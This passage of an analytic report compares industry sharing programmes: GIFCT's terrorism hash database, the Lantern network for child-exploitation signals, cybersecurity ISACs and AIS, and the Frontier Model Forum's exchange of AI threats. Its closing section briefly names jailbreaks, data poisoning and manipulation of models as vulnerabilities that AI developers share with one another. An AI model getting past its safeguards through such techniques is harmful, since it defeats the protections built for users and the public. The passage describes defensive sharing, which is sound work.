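| Activations that opened the database to an attacker's content | 4 | 2 | 7 |

Activations doubled in 2025, but the number that produced new hashes fell by half. Most of the other activations were alerts about attacks with no attacker's video to share. The rise to seven hash-producing activations in 2026 is more significant because each one gave members new files to look for.

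### UN lists and far-right material

At first the database accepted only images and videos from organisations on the UN Security Council's sanctions list for Al-Qaida and ISIL. Critics objected that this left out most far-right violence. The manifesto that Anders Breivik released before he killed 77 people in Norway in 2011, for example, did not come from a listed group. GIFCT (2021) cited the manifesto at the start of a review of the rules.

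GIFCT has largely conceded the point. It acknowledges an "Islamist extremist-bias" in the wider counterterrorism field and says it is working to address this. In 2019 it began accepting attackers' recordings of their own violence, and after the 2021 review it added manifestos and branded propaganda. Members can now justify an entry by the behaviour it shows, without relying on any government's list.

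GIFCT breaks its figures down by behaviour and attack, not ideology, so it is harder to tell whether the contents have become more balanced. About 56% of the hashes with an attack label relate to the far-right attacks in Christchurch, Buffalo and Halle, Germany. But only about one hash in eight has such a label, and the rest could still come mostly from UN-listed groups.

### News footage and evidence

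A hash can identify a clip but can't show why someone posted it. The same clip may appear in a propaganda channel, a news bulletin or a human rights group's archive. GIFCT acknowledged after the Buffalo attack that members were finding the footage "in a range of contexts".

GIFCT responds that every member reviews matches under its own policy. That is a safeguard at a company with enough reviewers who know the language and the conflict. But GIFCT's rules also allow members to remove every match and deal with complaints later, which a small company, or a large one during an emergency, may prefer. GIFCT publishes no figures on how many members review matches before removing them, or on how often they restore a file, so the size of the problem is unknown.

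The Perpetrator Content Incident doesn't cover film shot by witnesses, which is often the most useful evidence. This makes members less likely to hash a witness's video as terrorist material, but it also leaves each company to decide alone how to handle such footage. ISD, a research group on extremism, notes that the crisis protocols of GIFCT, the EU and the Christchurch Call largely don't address this question. VOX-Pol's *After the Attack* points out that bystander footage can go viral within minutes and reach a global audience without the news media, so the gap is growing.

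### Checking the entries

GIFCT has published nothing comparable to the outside audit of NCMEC's list. A member could add material unrelated to terrorism, by mistake or on purpose, and other companies would act on it. Open Rights Group's *Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism* reports that the adult website FanCentro claimed in legal filings that its rival OnlyFans had placed hashes of FanCentro performers' content in the database. Without an audit, outsiders cannot independently check this allegation.

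GIFCT's database would be hard to audit, mainly because GIFCT holds only the hashes. The original files stay with the companies that found them, and each company deletes its copies after a set period to comply with privacy law. An auditor would have to visit each company and would find some of the files gone. Members sometimes withdraw a hash once they no longer have the file, which is sensible, but GIFCT doesn't report how many hashes without files remain. Size is a smaller obstacle, since GIFCT has fewer distinct items than NCMEC's auditors checked.

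GIFCT relies on members to check one another's hashes. A member can record whether it agrees with a hash's labels and whether the hash belongs in the database, and other members can see the response. Most responses express agreement, but only about 2% of hashes had any feedback at the end of 2024, and the share was the same a year later. Because members choose which hashes to comment on, their agreement is weak evidence about the other 98%.

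In 2024 a team from START, a US terrorism research consortium, led a review of the database's inclusion criteria with members and experts from six government and civil society organisations. The review produced recommendations on transparency and accuracy for GIFCT to carry out during 2025, according to GIFCT's *Hash-Sharing Database Review*. Better criteria should reduce future mistakes, but finding existing mistakes still requires someone to look at the files.

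### Copies on services outside GIFCT

To join GIFCT, a company must ban terrorist activity in its public rules, handle user reports and appeals, publish regular transparency reports and commit to respecting human rights. These conditions give some protection against misuse of the database, but they also exclude services that barely moderate, where copies of terrorist material are likely to last longest.

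GIFCT has responded by helping more companies qualify. Since 2025 its own staff have advised applicants on their policies and reports, and a record seven companies joined that year. X, which was one of GIFCT's four founders when it was called Twitter, left the same year. According to GIFCT, it left to concentrate on its own safety work. Only members can use the database, so X, one of the services where the Buffalo video spread, no longer receives the new hashes that members add.

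Advice can reach more companies than hashes do. GIFCT worked with the British government on a study of how terrorists use file-sharing services, which often host the copies that people link to from elsewhere. *GIFCT Partners with UK Home Office on File Sharing Report* (Mellea and G., 2026) gives the main findings and recommendations, but only members can read the full study. File hosts outside GIFCT, which may need the study most, get only this summary.

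### Matches and removals

GIFCT publishes the size of the database, its labels, the number of hashes for each attack, the share of hashes with feedback, and a dated list of activations. It does not publish how many matches members found, how many files they removed, or how quickly they acted. The Counter Extremism Project's *GIFCT Webinar Reveals Little About Use of Hashing Database* criticized this omission when the database had 200,000 hashes. The database has since grown twelvefold, and the 2025 report still does not include these figures.

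GIFCT may not have figures on matches or the actions that followed, because its members run the matching on their own systems and decide what to do with the results. Its *Handbook on Measuring and Evaluating Incident Response Online* (2023) nevertheless suggests recording how long it takes to activate the framework and to act on content or accounts. A member could count the matches under a single attack's label without revealing anything about its users.

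So far, the evidence of results comes mainly from members' testimonials. In GIFCT's 2024 report, Twitch said the alerts helped it "act faster" and that it had passed useful intelligence to other platforms. Twitch hosted the Buffalo stream, so it is in a good position to know. But it gave no times or numbers, and GIFCT chose which testimonials to print, so they can't establish how much faster members act or how many copies they stop.

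## Passing on leads about offenders' accounts

A hash can help a company find another copy of a video, but not the person who posted it and has since opened an account on another service. Lantern's members therefore share details about people as well as files, including usernames and email addresses. These leads can expose an offender on several services, but a wrong lead can cause several companies to ban an innocent person as a suspected child abuser. Many of Lantern's rules exist to prevent such mistakes.

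### Joining Lantern and using ThreatExchange

Lantern is free, but companies have to apply to join. The Tech Coalition checks that an applicant has staff who can review signals and investigate by hand, and a privacy policy that tells users how the company shares their information. Existing members also see the application, according to BSR's *Tech Coalition Human Rights Impact Assessment of the Lantern Program* (2023). The Tech Coalition commissioned the assessment from BSR, a responsible-business consultancy, before Lantern launched. A successful applicant signs a legal agreement with the other members and must then complete training and a compliance review every year. In 2024, 25 of the 26 members met the requirements and the other had to leave, according to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024*.

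Members exchange signals on ThreatExchange, Meta's sharing platform. An entry there combines a fact, such as a web address, with one company's opinion of it. Meta's *ThreatExchange UI Overview* explains that the opinion can include how malicious a team thinks the item is and when the team first saw it. The company that uploads an entry can share it with everyone on ThreatExchange, a fixed group, or particular teams at particular companies. Only approved members can see Lantern's entries, and since 2024 members have been able to limit a signal to chosen partners.

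### From Meta to 18 Cash App accounts

One case in the Tech Coalition's 2025 report began with a police request to Meta about an ongoing investigation. A man was sharing original abuse material of a child and arranging exploitation that seemed to involve payments. Meta's investigators found attempts to set up meetings with children in exchange for money, goods or services. They also found signs of a network whose members could reach children directly, including a mother and a babysitter who claimed to have had sexual contact with children.

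Meta sent a report to NCMEC and uploaded signals to Lantern. A Lantern member has to review a signal by hand before uploading it. The member then adds at least one tag, rates the severity of the violation and confirms that it has done the review.

Payment firms see only part of the information in Lantern. During the pilot that brought them in, they used a separate database, and technology companies could add a case only after confirming that money was involved. The Tech Coalition reported that, in early results, the most useful leads for payment firms seemed to be confirmed transactions with a known date and amount. It also found that the firms often received too little context to investigate properly.

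Block, which had both the signals and Meta's description of the case, found 18 Cash App accounts connected to suspected sales or purchases of abuse material. Lantern does not support automatic enforcement based on a match, so Block had to review the accounts and find a breach of its own rules before closing them. This is stricter than the usual practice with NCMEC's hash list, where a company may let its software block a match immediately. Block closed the accounts, banned the users and reported the activity to the authorities. Microsoft took action against several Xbox accounts linked to the same case.

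In the last step, feedback, a recipient can report the outcome and mark the entry with a reaction such as "HELPFUL" or "SAW_THIS_TOO", two examples from Meta's *React to/Give feedback on existing signals*. But Block, as a financial institution, cannot upload its own signals. If it had found an unfamiliar email address behind one of the 18 accounts, it could not have passed the address to Meta or Microsoft through Lantern.

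The file host MEGA, which has no such restriction, was able to follow up on a lead from Meta in another case. Meta had found a 13-year-old girl in Brazil who appeared to have distributed abuse material and may have abused her infant sibling. MEGA opened a link that Meta had shared, confirmed that it led to abuse material, disabled it and closed four accounts. It then found further accounts and sent new signals to the other members.

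Police later confirmed that Meta's information had contributed to several arrests in the Cash App case. The closed Cash App and Xbox accounts are better evidence of what Lantern added than the arrests are, because the police were investigating before Meta uploaded anything and Meta also reported to NCMEC. The Tech Coalition gives no dates for the case, so the delay between Meta's discovery and Block's action is unknown.

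### Many web addresses, few accounts

The number of signals more than tripled in 2025, but the number that contained account information fell by 87%.

| Type of signal | 2024 | 2025 | Share of 2025 total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web addresses | 141,923 | 574,702 | 58.4% |
| Hashes | 101,285 | 369,230 | 37.5% |
| Keywords and AI prompts | 367 | 32,729 | 3.3% |
| Account information | 52,761 | 6,941 | 0.7% |
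| Total | 296,336 | 983,602 | |

This is an odd result for a programme that said in 2024 it would favour small, high-quality uploads over bulk data. The Tech Coalition acknowledges the decline in account information and wants to reverse it, but does not explain it. Privacy law may be part of the reason. When BSR spoke to members in 2023, some said sharing personal data might conflict with their privacy policies, and some companies' lawyers were advising against taking part.

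Signals about offenders' accounts are scarce, but they may well be the most valuable because they concern a person who could be in contact with a child now. The best evidence comes from a small 2024 pilot. One company noticed that offenders kept opening new accounts, posting abuse material and telling viewers to contact them under particular usernames on a second company's service. It confirmed the usernames and sent them directly to the second company, which investigated and took action on 73.5% of them.

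That is a very high rate, but these were unusually good leads, because the offenders had advertised the usernames and the first company knew which service they belonged to. A username that an investigator comes across might belong to somebody else on another service, so the typical account signal probably has a lower rate. The Tech Coalition does not say how many usernames the pilot covered.

Account signals can also lead to offenders whom the receiving company had not noticed. Twitch shared signals that led Meta to the Facebook account of a man in Britain who appeared to be coercing several boys into producing abuse material. He seemed to be the head coach of a children's football academy, and he posed as a teenage girl on Instagram. Meta reported its additional findings to NCMEC, and British police later confirmed that they had arrested him. Twitch had already made its own report, so the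 police might have found him anyway, but Meta's findings gave them more information.

In a 2024 case, Meta was investigating accounts in Nigeria that used sexual images to extort money, and it shared the Snap identifiers it found. Investigators from the two companies then discussed the context on a call, and Snap added its own findings. At least one other company used the information to recognise the same kind of extortion on its service. Investigators have time for such conversations in only a few cases.

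Web addresses can also lead to offenders' accounts. During Lantern's pilot phase, MEGA shared addresses it had already removed from its service. Meta's specialists investigated related activity on Facebook and Instagram, and the company removed more than 10,000 profiles, pages and accounts (Meta, 2023). A company that only added the addresses to a filter would have blocked the links but left the accounts in place.

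Many addresses come with little information. Most of those uploaded in 2024 had only a general tag for child sexual abuse material. The Tech Coalition suggests that members may have found them in advertisements or discussions and uploaded them without opening them. Reluctance to open such pages is understandable, but uploading them unopened would fit poorly with the rule that a member must manually confirm a violation first.

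How useful a web address is also depends on which company receives it. Members shared 5,641 signals related to AI-generated or AI-altered material in 2025, up from 327 the year before. All of them were web addresses, and the most common kind led to "undressing" services, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. An app store can remove such a service and a social network can block links to it, but a games company may have little use for the address.

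### Manual access and stale signals

Most members still used ThreatExchange's manual interface in 2025, when about 2,700 new signals arrived on an average day. Spending 30 seconds on each would take more than 22 hours a day, so a company without an API connection has to be selective. Tags help by letting members flag the other platforms involved in a case. Members flagged 24 platforms in 2025, up from ten in 2024.

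Companies can use an API connection without breaking the ban on automatic enforcement, because software can look for matches and leave the decision to a person. The number of connected companies is growing slowly. It rose from two to five in 2025, and three more tried the API successfully at a hackathon in 2026, according to the Tech Coalition's *Initiate 2026* (2026). Another five worked through some of the steps needed to join or contribute.

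The Tech Coalition also worries that some signals are stale by the time they arrive. It wants members to prioritize recent events, because recipients may already have found and dealt with older activity. Some signals have also stopped working as offenders changed their methods. ThreatExchange can record when a company first saw an item, so the Tech Coalition may already have the data to calculate how old signals are when members upload them, but it has not published a figure.

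Old signals can still be useful. One new member compared past signals with recent high-risk conversations on its service and found several users who were discussing the sexual abuse of their own children. It took action against these users and reported them to NCMEC. A strict limit on the age of signals might have prevented the member from finding them. It makes more sense to show recipients the newest signals first and keep older ones searchable for as long as the retention rules allow.

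### Reported actions in 2024 and 2025

Lantern's members report what action they took because of a signal, which GIFCT's members do not do publicly. The figures exclude action the uploading company had already taken. The 2023 column is the Tech Coalition's three-year total minus the figures for the two later years.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 30,989 | 102,082 | 31,504 | −69% |
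| Web addresses | 389 | 135,077 | 27,646 | −80% |
| Pieces of content | 1,293 | 7,048 | 17,778 | +152% |
| Companies reporting | Fewer than 12 | 10 | 26 | |

Lantern's reported results were much lower in 2025 than in 2024, despite more than three times as many signals, but the fall in web addresses is mostly due to a change in definition. In 2024 the Tech Coalition counted 12,033 addresses that hosting companies had removed and 123,044 that other companies had blocked users from sharing. In 2025 it used a single category for addresses and pages "detected and enforced against". If companies had stopped counting most of the blocked addresses, the total would have dropped sharply even if their actions had not changed. The 2025 figure is 130% higher than the 2024 figure for removals alone.

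Counting blocked addresses can also overstate success, because a company could presumably add a long list of addresses to its filter and count every one, whether or not any user had tried to post it. Those 123,044 blocks from a single year make up more than a third of the 353,806 enforcement actions that the Tech Coalition reports for Lantern since 2023.

The definition of content also changed. The 2024 figure covered abuse material that companies had removed, while the 2025 figure covers any photo, video or other content they acted against for violations related to child sexual exploitation. Some of the 152% rise may therefore come from the broader definition.

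The fall in accounts is harder to explain away, because the definition stayed the same. Reporting is voluntary, so the true number for 2025 may be higher than 31,504. But reporting was also voluntary in 2024, when far fewer companies reported, and the additional companies should have pushed the total up. A single upload from MEGA led Meta to remove more than 10,000 profiles, pages and accounts, so a few investigations of that size in 2024 could account for the difference. The similar totals for 2023 and 2025 are consistent with this, although Lantern had only 12 members at the end of 2023 and, according to the Tech Coalition, not all of them supplied figures.

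It is also possible that Lantern really led to fewer bans because members shared so much less account information. The published figures aren't enough to tell, because the Tech Coalition gives only combined totals for all members. It also warns that year-to-year changes partly reflect how companies process signals and track outcomes. In 2026 it plans to collect outcomes throughout the year in fixed fields on ThreatExchange, which should make later comparisons more reliable. It also wants members to record matches with accounts they had already removed, which would show how many signals arrive too late.

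The Tech Coalition's publications disagree about some of these numbers. Its 2025 report on Lantern gives 31,504 accounts in most places and 31,485 in one, a trivial difference. A larger mistake appears in its *2025 Transparency report*, a web page about all its work, which lists 27,646 pieces of content and 17,778 web addresses. The *Lantern 2025 transparency report*, the programme's summary page, reverses the two figures. The summary page must be right, because Lantern's total for content over all three years is only 26,119.

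### Wrong accusations and appeals

BSR supported Lantern's aim but worried that sharing would spread one company's mistakes to others. Suppose a company wrongly identifies a user as a groomer and uploads the account details. Other companies can't see the conversation that led to the accusation, and several may ban the user. The user must then appeal to each company separately, possibly without knowing which one made the accusation. BSR pointed out that some harm, such as an arrest or a lost job, may be irreversible even if every company restores the user's account.

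The risk of a false accusation is higher for grooming than for abuse images, because companies have no standard definition of grooming. BSR noted that people have accused members of the LGBTQ community of grooming for discussing sexual orientation or gender identity with young people online. It thought sex workers and speakers of languages with few moderators were also more likely to be falsely accused. Keywords can be particularly misleading, because the company receiving them doesn't know how people used them on the original service.

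Lantern's main protection against such errors is independent review by each recipient, but this works only if companies carry out the reviews. BSR warned in 2023 that some members might act on signals automatically because they had too few moderators or feared legal trouble if they ignored a warning. The Tech Coalition has since required applicants to confirm in more detail that they have enough staff for manual review. It also requires members to complete an annual compliance survey, though a survey is more likely to reveal misunderstandings of the rules than knowing violations.

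BSR made 19 recommendations. By the time the Tech Coalition announced Lantern, it had carried out nine and was pursuing or investigating the other ten. The safeguards now include limits on how long signals stay in the database, regular reviews of whether they still belong there, mandatory training and two-factor authentication. Members must also have an appeals process and remove signals that no longer apply.

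Members removed 44,210 signals in 2025, including 453 that contained account information. A member may remove a signal because the retention period has ended or because the signal should not have been there. The Tech Coalition keeps only each signal's type and removal date, which protects the people concerned but means nobody can tell from its records how many of the 453 were mistakes.

BSR was also concerned about government access, since a shared database of suspects would interest police everywhere, including in repressive states. Members promise not to accept signals from governments and to disclose any official request about Lantern within 14 days. In 2024, three companies told the Tech Coalition that they had received such requests. The Tech Coalition's policy is to refuse any requests it receives itself whenever possible, and otherwise to hand over as little as the law allows. Police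 requests can still lead to signals in Lantern, as in the Cash App case, where one prompted Meta to investigate and Meta then uploaded signals from its investigation.

BSR also saw a risk in Meta hosting Lantern, because the Tech Coalition depends on one of its members for the platform and any changes to it. The legal agreement allows the Tech Coalition to move Lantern to another host, but it would have to find one, and Meta currently provides the service for free.

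The rules on children have changed most. In 2023 Lantern barred all information about users under 18, except hashes of abuse material. BSR advised keeping the ban unless evidence showed that such data was necessary to protect children. In 2025 the Tech Coalition introduced a procedure for sharing data about minors who are the main perpetrators. The procedure limits who receives the signal and requires extra checks and a special tag.

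The Tech Coalition said it made the change because companies were detecting more such offenders. Both of its published Brazilian cases involve suspects under 18. They give some support to the new procedure, because other companies found accounts they might otherwise have missed, but they are weaker evidence that sharing was necessary to rescue a child. Brazilian police protected the infant in the 13-year-old's case, but Meta had also reported that case to NCMEC, and that report alone may have been enough.

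Involving payment firms creates a further problem, because a person who wrongly loses a payment account may be unable to receive wages or pay bills. In a separate review after the financial pilot, BSR called for strict enforcement of the existing rules and continued checks on whether applicants could handle appeals and government requests properly.

Outsiders still can't check how often Lantern harms innocent people. BSR recommended that the Tech Coalition publish the number of unsubstantiated signals and wrongful account removals, but the Coalition's reports for 2024 and 2025 contain neither figure. BSR also recommended looking into independent audits and access for researchers. The explanation under that recommendation describes how Twitch's viewers report content, apparently left over from a different assessment, so the Coalition got no advice on how an audit might work. The Coalition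 replied with a promise only to explore whether privacy law would permit an audit.

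## Sharing signs of cyberattack through sector centres

An innocent person can lose several accounts because of a wrong lead on Lantern, so a human has to review every match. Companies that warn each other about cyberattacks can more often let software act on the warnings, because most of what they share describes machines. If a bank wrongly blocks a web domain, its employees can't open a page until someone corrects the mistake. Companies in the same sector exchange these warnings through an ISAC, which collects reports from its members, checks them and sends them on.

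### From one member's report to an alert

An exchange usually begins when a member finds something suspicious on its network, such as a phishing email or a program that contacts an unfamiliar server. Its security team picks out the indicators of compromise, removes details about customers and employees, and submits what remains to the centre. The centre can withhold the member's name from other members. Otherwise, a bank might not report a break-in, because its rivals could learn of it before its customers did.

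The centre's analysts then check whether the item is malicious and whether it is new to them. The Center for Internet Security, a non-profit organisation, runs MS-ISAC, the centre for US state and local governments. Its *Impact of Federal Funding Cuts to the Value of MS-ISAC CTI* describes comparing new data with existing data, adding detail and deleting whatever is stale or wrong. If a threat looks likely to spread, the analysts write an alert. When MS-ISAC helps one member with something new, its senior vice president Carlos Kizzee wants to "push it out across our membership" immediately, according to the National Association of Counties' *Cybersecurity group retools after funding cut* (2026).

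Some centres also collect data themselves. MS-ISAC has about 1,100 intrusion sensors on government networks, so it can spot an attack even if the victim is too busy to report it.

Members receive the results as written alerts, which can explain how an attack works and what to do about it, and as automatic feeds, which go straight into security software. A feed can add a malicious domain to a firewall without anyone retyping it. FS-ISAC, the centre for financial firms, provides both alerts and feeds.

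### STIX, TAXII and the Traffic Light Protocol

STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression) is a common format for describing threats, so that different companies' software can read the same record. A STIX record for a malicious domain contains the pattern to look for and the date from which it is valid. The sender can add an expiry date, a confidence score, and links to the malware or the group behind the attack.

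TAXII (Trusted Automated Exchange of Intelligence Information) is a standard method for delivering such records. The centre keeps them on a server, and each member's software regularly checks the server for anything new. As with hash lists, the delay depends partly on how often the software checks.

Some security products don't support the latest versions of these standards. CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, named this as an obstacle in the DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025). Federal agencies were receiving indicators they could not load into their tools.

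The Traffic Light Protocol is a set of labels that show recipients who else may see an item. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains it. The current version has five labels.

| Label | Who may see the item |
|---|---|
| Red | Only the individual people who received it |
| Amber+Strict | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| Amber | The same people, and clients of the organisation who need to know |
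| Green | The recipient's wider community, such as its sector, but not the public |
| Clear | Anyone |

A strict label protects the victim of an attack but can leave others exposed. A security contractor can warn the banks it protects about an item labelled Amber, but not about one labelled Amber+Strict. Space ISAC, which has more than 120 members, uses these Traffic Light Protocol labels to control who sees its reports, its chair Visner (2026) told a congressional subcommittee. The labels rely on trust, since a recipient can technically forward an item to anyone.

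### A malicious domain at four banks

In this invented example, an attacker registers a domain that resembles a payroll provider's. On Tuesday morning, the attacker emails employees at four banks a link to a fake login page.

| Time | Event | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 8:00 | The first emails arrive | |
| 9:30 | Bank A's security team confirms that the page is fake | 1 h 30 min after the first emails |
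| 10:15 | Bank A removes personal details and submits the domain with a Green label | 45 min after confirmation |
| 11:15 | The centre's analyst checks the domain and publishes it without naming Bank A | 1 h after submission |
| 11:30 | Bank B's software collects the STIX record and blocks the domain | 15 min after publication |
| 15:15 | An employee at Bank C reads the alert and blocks the domain by hand | 4 h after publication |
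| 18:00 | The attacker abandons the domain | |
| Wednesday, 2:00 | Bank D's nightly download arrives, and its software blocks the domain | 14 h 45 min after publication |

The domain was dangerous for ten hours. Bank B blocked it for six and a half of those hours and Bank C for less than three. Bank D blocked it only after the attacker had stopped using it.

A faster feed would have helped Bank D, but it couldn't have shortened the three and a quarter hours before publication, when people were noticing and checking the attack. The centre could have saved an hour by skipping its own check, but then if Bank A had submitted the real payroll provider's domain by mistake, every bank with an automatic feed would have blocked it.

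Indicators lose value because attackers can replace them. A new domain costs a few dollars and takes minutes to register. An attacker's methods, such as posing as a payroll provider, tend to last longer. An old indicator can also become wrong. If an attacker gives up a rented server, its network address may pass to an innocent customer, and companies still blocking the address will block that customer. Expiry dates reduce this problem if senders fill them in.

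Bank D can still search its records for employees who visited the fake page on Tuesday, then reset those employees' passwords. The US Treasury searches its own network in the same way, using indicators it receives, according to the Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025).

### Membership, output and speed

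FS-ISAC has more than 5,000 member firms in 75 countries, according to its *2025 Year in Review*. In 2025 it introduced calls that give members first-hand information and advice within hours of an incident being announced. An announcement may come long after the break-in, so this doesn't show how soon members hear of an attack. The review gives no measured delays and no count of indicators.

FS-ISAC describes some cases in which members used its information. One member acted on information about a breach at another company before the story reached the news. Another used two reports about fraudulent North Korean IT workers to identify someone who had applied for 12 technical jobs at the firm. FS-ISAC chose these examples, so they can't show how often its information helps. But the second shows how written reports can be useful, since a list of malicious domains would probably not have exposed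 a job applicant.

Health-ISAC sent more than 1,300 targeted alerts in 2025, or about 25 a week. It also added analysts in the Asia-Pacific region so that someone is on duty at all hours. RH-ISAC, the retail and hospitality centre, produced 959 reports, about a quarter of which appear to have been daily summaries of dark web activity. These totals don't show which centre is more useful, because a warning about an urgent threat and a routine summary each count once.

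Many attacks cross sectors. A flaw in widely used software can affect banks, hospitals and shops on the same day. The centres therefore also exchange information through the National Council of ISACs, as IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* explains. IT-ISAC, which serves technology companies, cites this exchange in arguing against a planned separate centre for AI threats.

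The newest centre, C2 ISAC, has only eight founding members. AT&T, Charter, Comcast, Cox, Lumen, T-Mobile, Verizon and Zayo announced it in May 2026 and expected it to start work in June, according to AT&T's *Eight Leading U.S. Communications Firms Form C2 ISAC to Strengthen Cybersecurity Collaboration* (2026). Their chief information security officers make up its first board. An older communications centre, founded in 1984, brings companies together with government agencies.

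These carriers have good reason to share information about attacks. At the hearing where Visner testified, Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, described a Chinese espionage campaign known as Salt Typhoon. The hackers had broken into at least nine US telecommunications and internet companies, including AT&T, Verizon and T-Mobile. Eight security chiefs who know each other may well share sensitive details more readily than thousands of firms would. But smaller carriers, which are also possible targets, may get the warnings late or not at all. The founders don't mention in their announcement how smaller carriers would receive the warnings.

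### MS-ISAC after federal funding

For more than 20 years, federal money let state and local governments join MS-ISAC for free. In March 2025 CISA cut $10 million, about half of the centre's budget. The remaining federal money stopped on 30 September 2025, when CISA's agreement with the Center for Internet Security ended. CISA (2025) called this the agreement's "planned end" and offered governments grants, free tools and expertise instead.

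MS-ISAC introduced membership fees in June 2025. Its membership fell 70%, from 18,574 organisations on the day the funding ended to 5,618 by June 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive. About half of the remaining members belong through 15 states that pay for all their local bodies. Washington State left because of a budget deficit, so nearly 500 local bodies lost access. Kentucky left after deciding that membership wasn't worth the cost.

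The fall in membership probably overstates the loss of usable information. The Center for Internet Security reports just over 7,500 subscribers to MS-ISAC's automatic feeds. Even if every subscriber was a separate member organisation, well over half of the old membership was not using the feeds. Some of those members may have read the alerts, but others may have done little more than sign up.

The Center for Internet Security says the quality of its information hasn't suffered. It has an interest in saying so because it now sells memberships, but some evidence supports the claim. MS-ISAC still receives data from about 400,000 protected devices and from its intrusion sensors, and the numbers of both have fallen only slightly. That should be enough data to produce good alerts for the remaining members. The alerts don't help the towns that left, which may also be the least able to replace the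 service. Only 254 of the 1,592 smallest jurisdictions that remain get free or discounted membership.

Statewide memberships had risen to 16 by November 2026, according to the National Association of Counties. The Center for Internet Security announces in *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services* that governments can also now use federal cybersecurity grants to pay the fees. Some federal money may therefore return to MS-ISAC, but only if states choose to spend it there.

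### Automated Indicator Sharing

The US government also runs its own free hub, Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS). The Department of Homeland Security launched it in 2016, after the 2015 cyber sharing law required the department to set up a way to receive threat information from companies. AIS serves every sector, and its software passes indicators directly between participants' machines. It hides the sender's identity, and staff review an item only if the software detects possible personal information.

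This makes AIS very fast. The DHS Office of Inspector General checked 34 unclassified items from 2023 and 2024 and judged that CISA had shared them on time. But that is a tiny sample of more than 11 million items, and fast sharing helps only if companies receive the items and can act on them. Participation has fallen sharply since 2020.

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
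| Federal participants | 52 | 21 | 18 | 17 | 18 |
| Other participants | 252 | 129 | 117 | 71 | 87 |
| Indicators and defensive measures shared | 12.0 million | 9.9 million | 0.8 million | 1.1 million | 10.3 million |

A 2024 inspector general's report gave two main causes for the decline up to 2022, according to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report*. CISA had no strategy for recruiting and keeping participants, and in May 2022 it stopped promoting AIS without explanation. At least one major organisation learned of AIS only through its own research. CISA had also planned an online marketplace to attract companies that could supply data, but it reorganised its offices and never launched the marketplace.

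The other cause was that one federal agency, which the inspector general didn't name, stopped sharing indicators because it had security concerns about moving data from its own system into AIS. It had supplied about nine million indicators, which explains why the volume collapsed in 2022, although most of the fall in participation had come a year earlier.

The recovery in 2024 depended on one participant, a cybersecurity platform that joined in March and supplied 89% of the items in the collection open to all participants and 83% of those in the federal collection. Without it, the total would have been about 1.5 million. CISA's total adds the collections together. The platform contributed more than four million items to each, so the total probably counts many items twice.

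The number of participants may understate how many companies AIS reaches, because some participants are ISACs that can pass items on to their members. The usefulness of the items is harder to judge. The inspector general asked 135 participants for their views, but only ten replied, all private organisations. Those it interviewed found AIS useful, but satisfied users may have been more likely to answer.

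AIS costs about $1 million a month to run. In 2025 CISA had no immediate plans to close it and expected to finish weighing its costs and benefits by the end of June 2026.

### Why more indicators can mean less use

AIS already had quality problems when it was at its largest. The DHS Office of Inspector General (2022) found that CISA made limited progress improving its threat information in 2019 and 2020, even as participation grew. Participants needed more context, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Must Improve Cyber Threat Data Sharing, DHS OIG Says*. A company can't tell from a network address alone whether it belongs to a spammer or a spy, or whether it is still dangerous.

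Participants have since told CISA that the number of indicators bothers them less than the difficulty of sorting them. AIS has no separate collections for individual sectors. Some security devices can hold only a limited list, so a hospital that tries to load every indicator may run out of room for the few that matter to hospitals. Longer lists also tend to contain more mistakes. AIS added about 13,500 items a day to its public collection in 2024. If one in a thousand were wrong, a company that blocked everything would add 13 or 14 harmless entries to its block list every day. CISA now attaches a score to each item so that participants can filter out the weaker ones.

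Combining feeds doesn't guarantee good coverage either. In *Reading the Tea Leaves*, Li and colleagues (2019) compared 47 feeds of network addresses and eight feeds of file hashes. Most of the addresses appeared in only one feed, and most feeds contained fewer than 2% of the addresses that a separate record showed scanning the internet for targets. Some feeds listed addresses belonging to content delivery networks, which many legitimate websites share, so blocking one could cut off those websites too.

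Paid feeds had similar gaps. *A Different Cup of TI?* (Bouwman et al., 2020) compared two leading commercial vendors. Even for 22 attacker groups that both vendors claimed to track, their indicators overlapped by only 2.5% to 4% on average. When both listed the same indicator, one vendor listed it an average of a month after the other, which is too late to block a phishing domain that lasts a day.

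Low overlap could mean that each feed covers a different part of a very large problem, which would be a reason to buy several. It could also mean that many entries are errors that no other feed has repeated. A buyer would have to check the entries to find out, and few companies have the staff for that.

When MS-ISAC analysts reviewed their sources in 2024, they found that some, including federal ones, contained only old items or copies from elsewhere. These federal sources supplied more than 35% of incoming data, but on average less than 2% of that data was both unique and shareable. Some of the rest may have been new information that MS-ISAC wasn't allowed to pass on. Still, the Center for Internet Security reports that removing or restricting the weak sources significantly reduced false positives.

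Bouwman and colleagues also interviewed 14 security professionals who used paid services. These users worried less about gaps in coverage than the researchers had expected, and mainly wanted to save their analysts' time. MS-ISAC's members seem to have similar priorities, since their favourite product is a series of technical reports that explain attacks in detail. In May 2024 the Treasury launched an automatic feed for financial institutions that combines several sources chosen for their sector, so a bank doesn't have to search through indicators meant for everyone.

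## Sharing flaws and threats between AI developers

Most of the leading US AI developers now exchange warnings about flaws and threats through the Frontier Model Forum. They can seldom use these warnings as easily as a bank can use a warning about a malicious web domain, which threatens every bank in much the same way and can simply be blocked. A prompt that defeats one model's safeguards may fail on another, so the recipient has to test it first. The warning may also explain how to do something dangerous.

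### The agreement of March 2025

All of the Forum's member companies signed the agreement, which the Frontier Model Forum announced on 28 March 2025. The Forum had spent about a year working out the scope and the legal protections with the companies' experts and lawyers. Members share voluntarily, and only about serious risks to national security and public safety. The agreement covers three categories:

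- Vulnerabilities are flaws that let someone get past a model's safeguards or interfere with how it works. Besides jailbreaks, they include data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the material a model learns from.
- Threats are attempts to gain access to a model or manipulate it without permission. A member could share what it knows about the attacker or the method, or pass on indicators of compromise.
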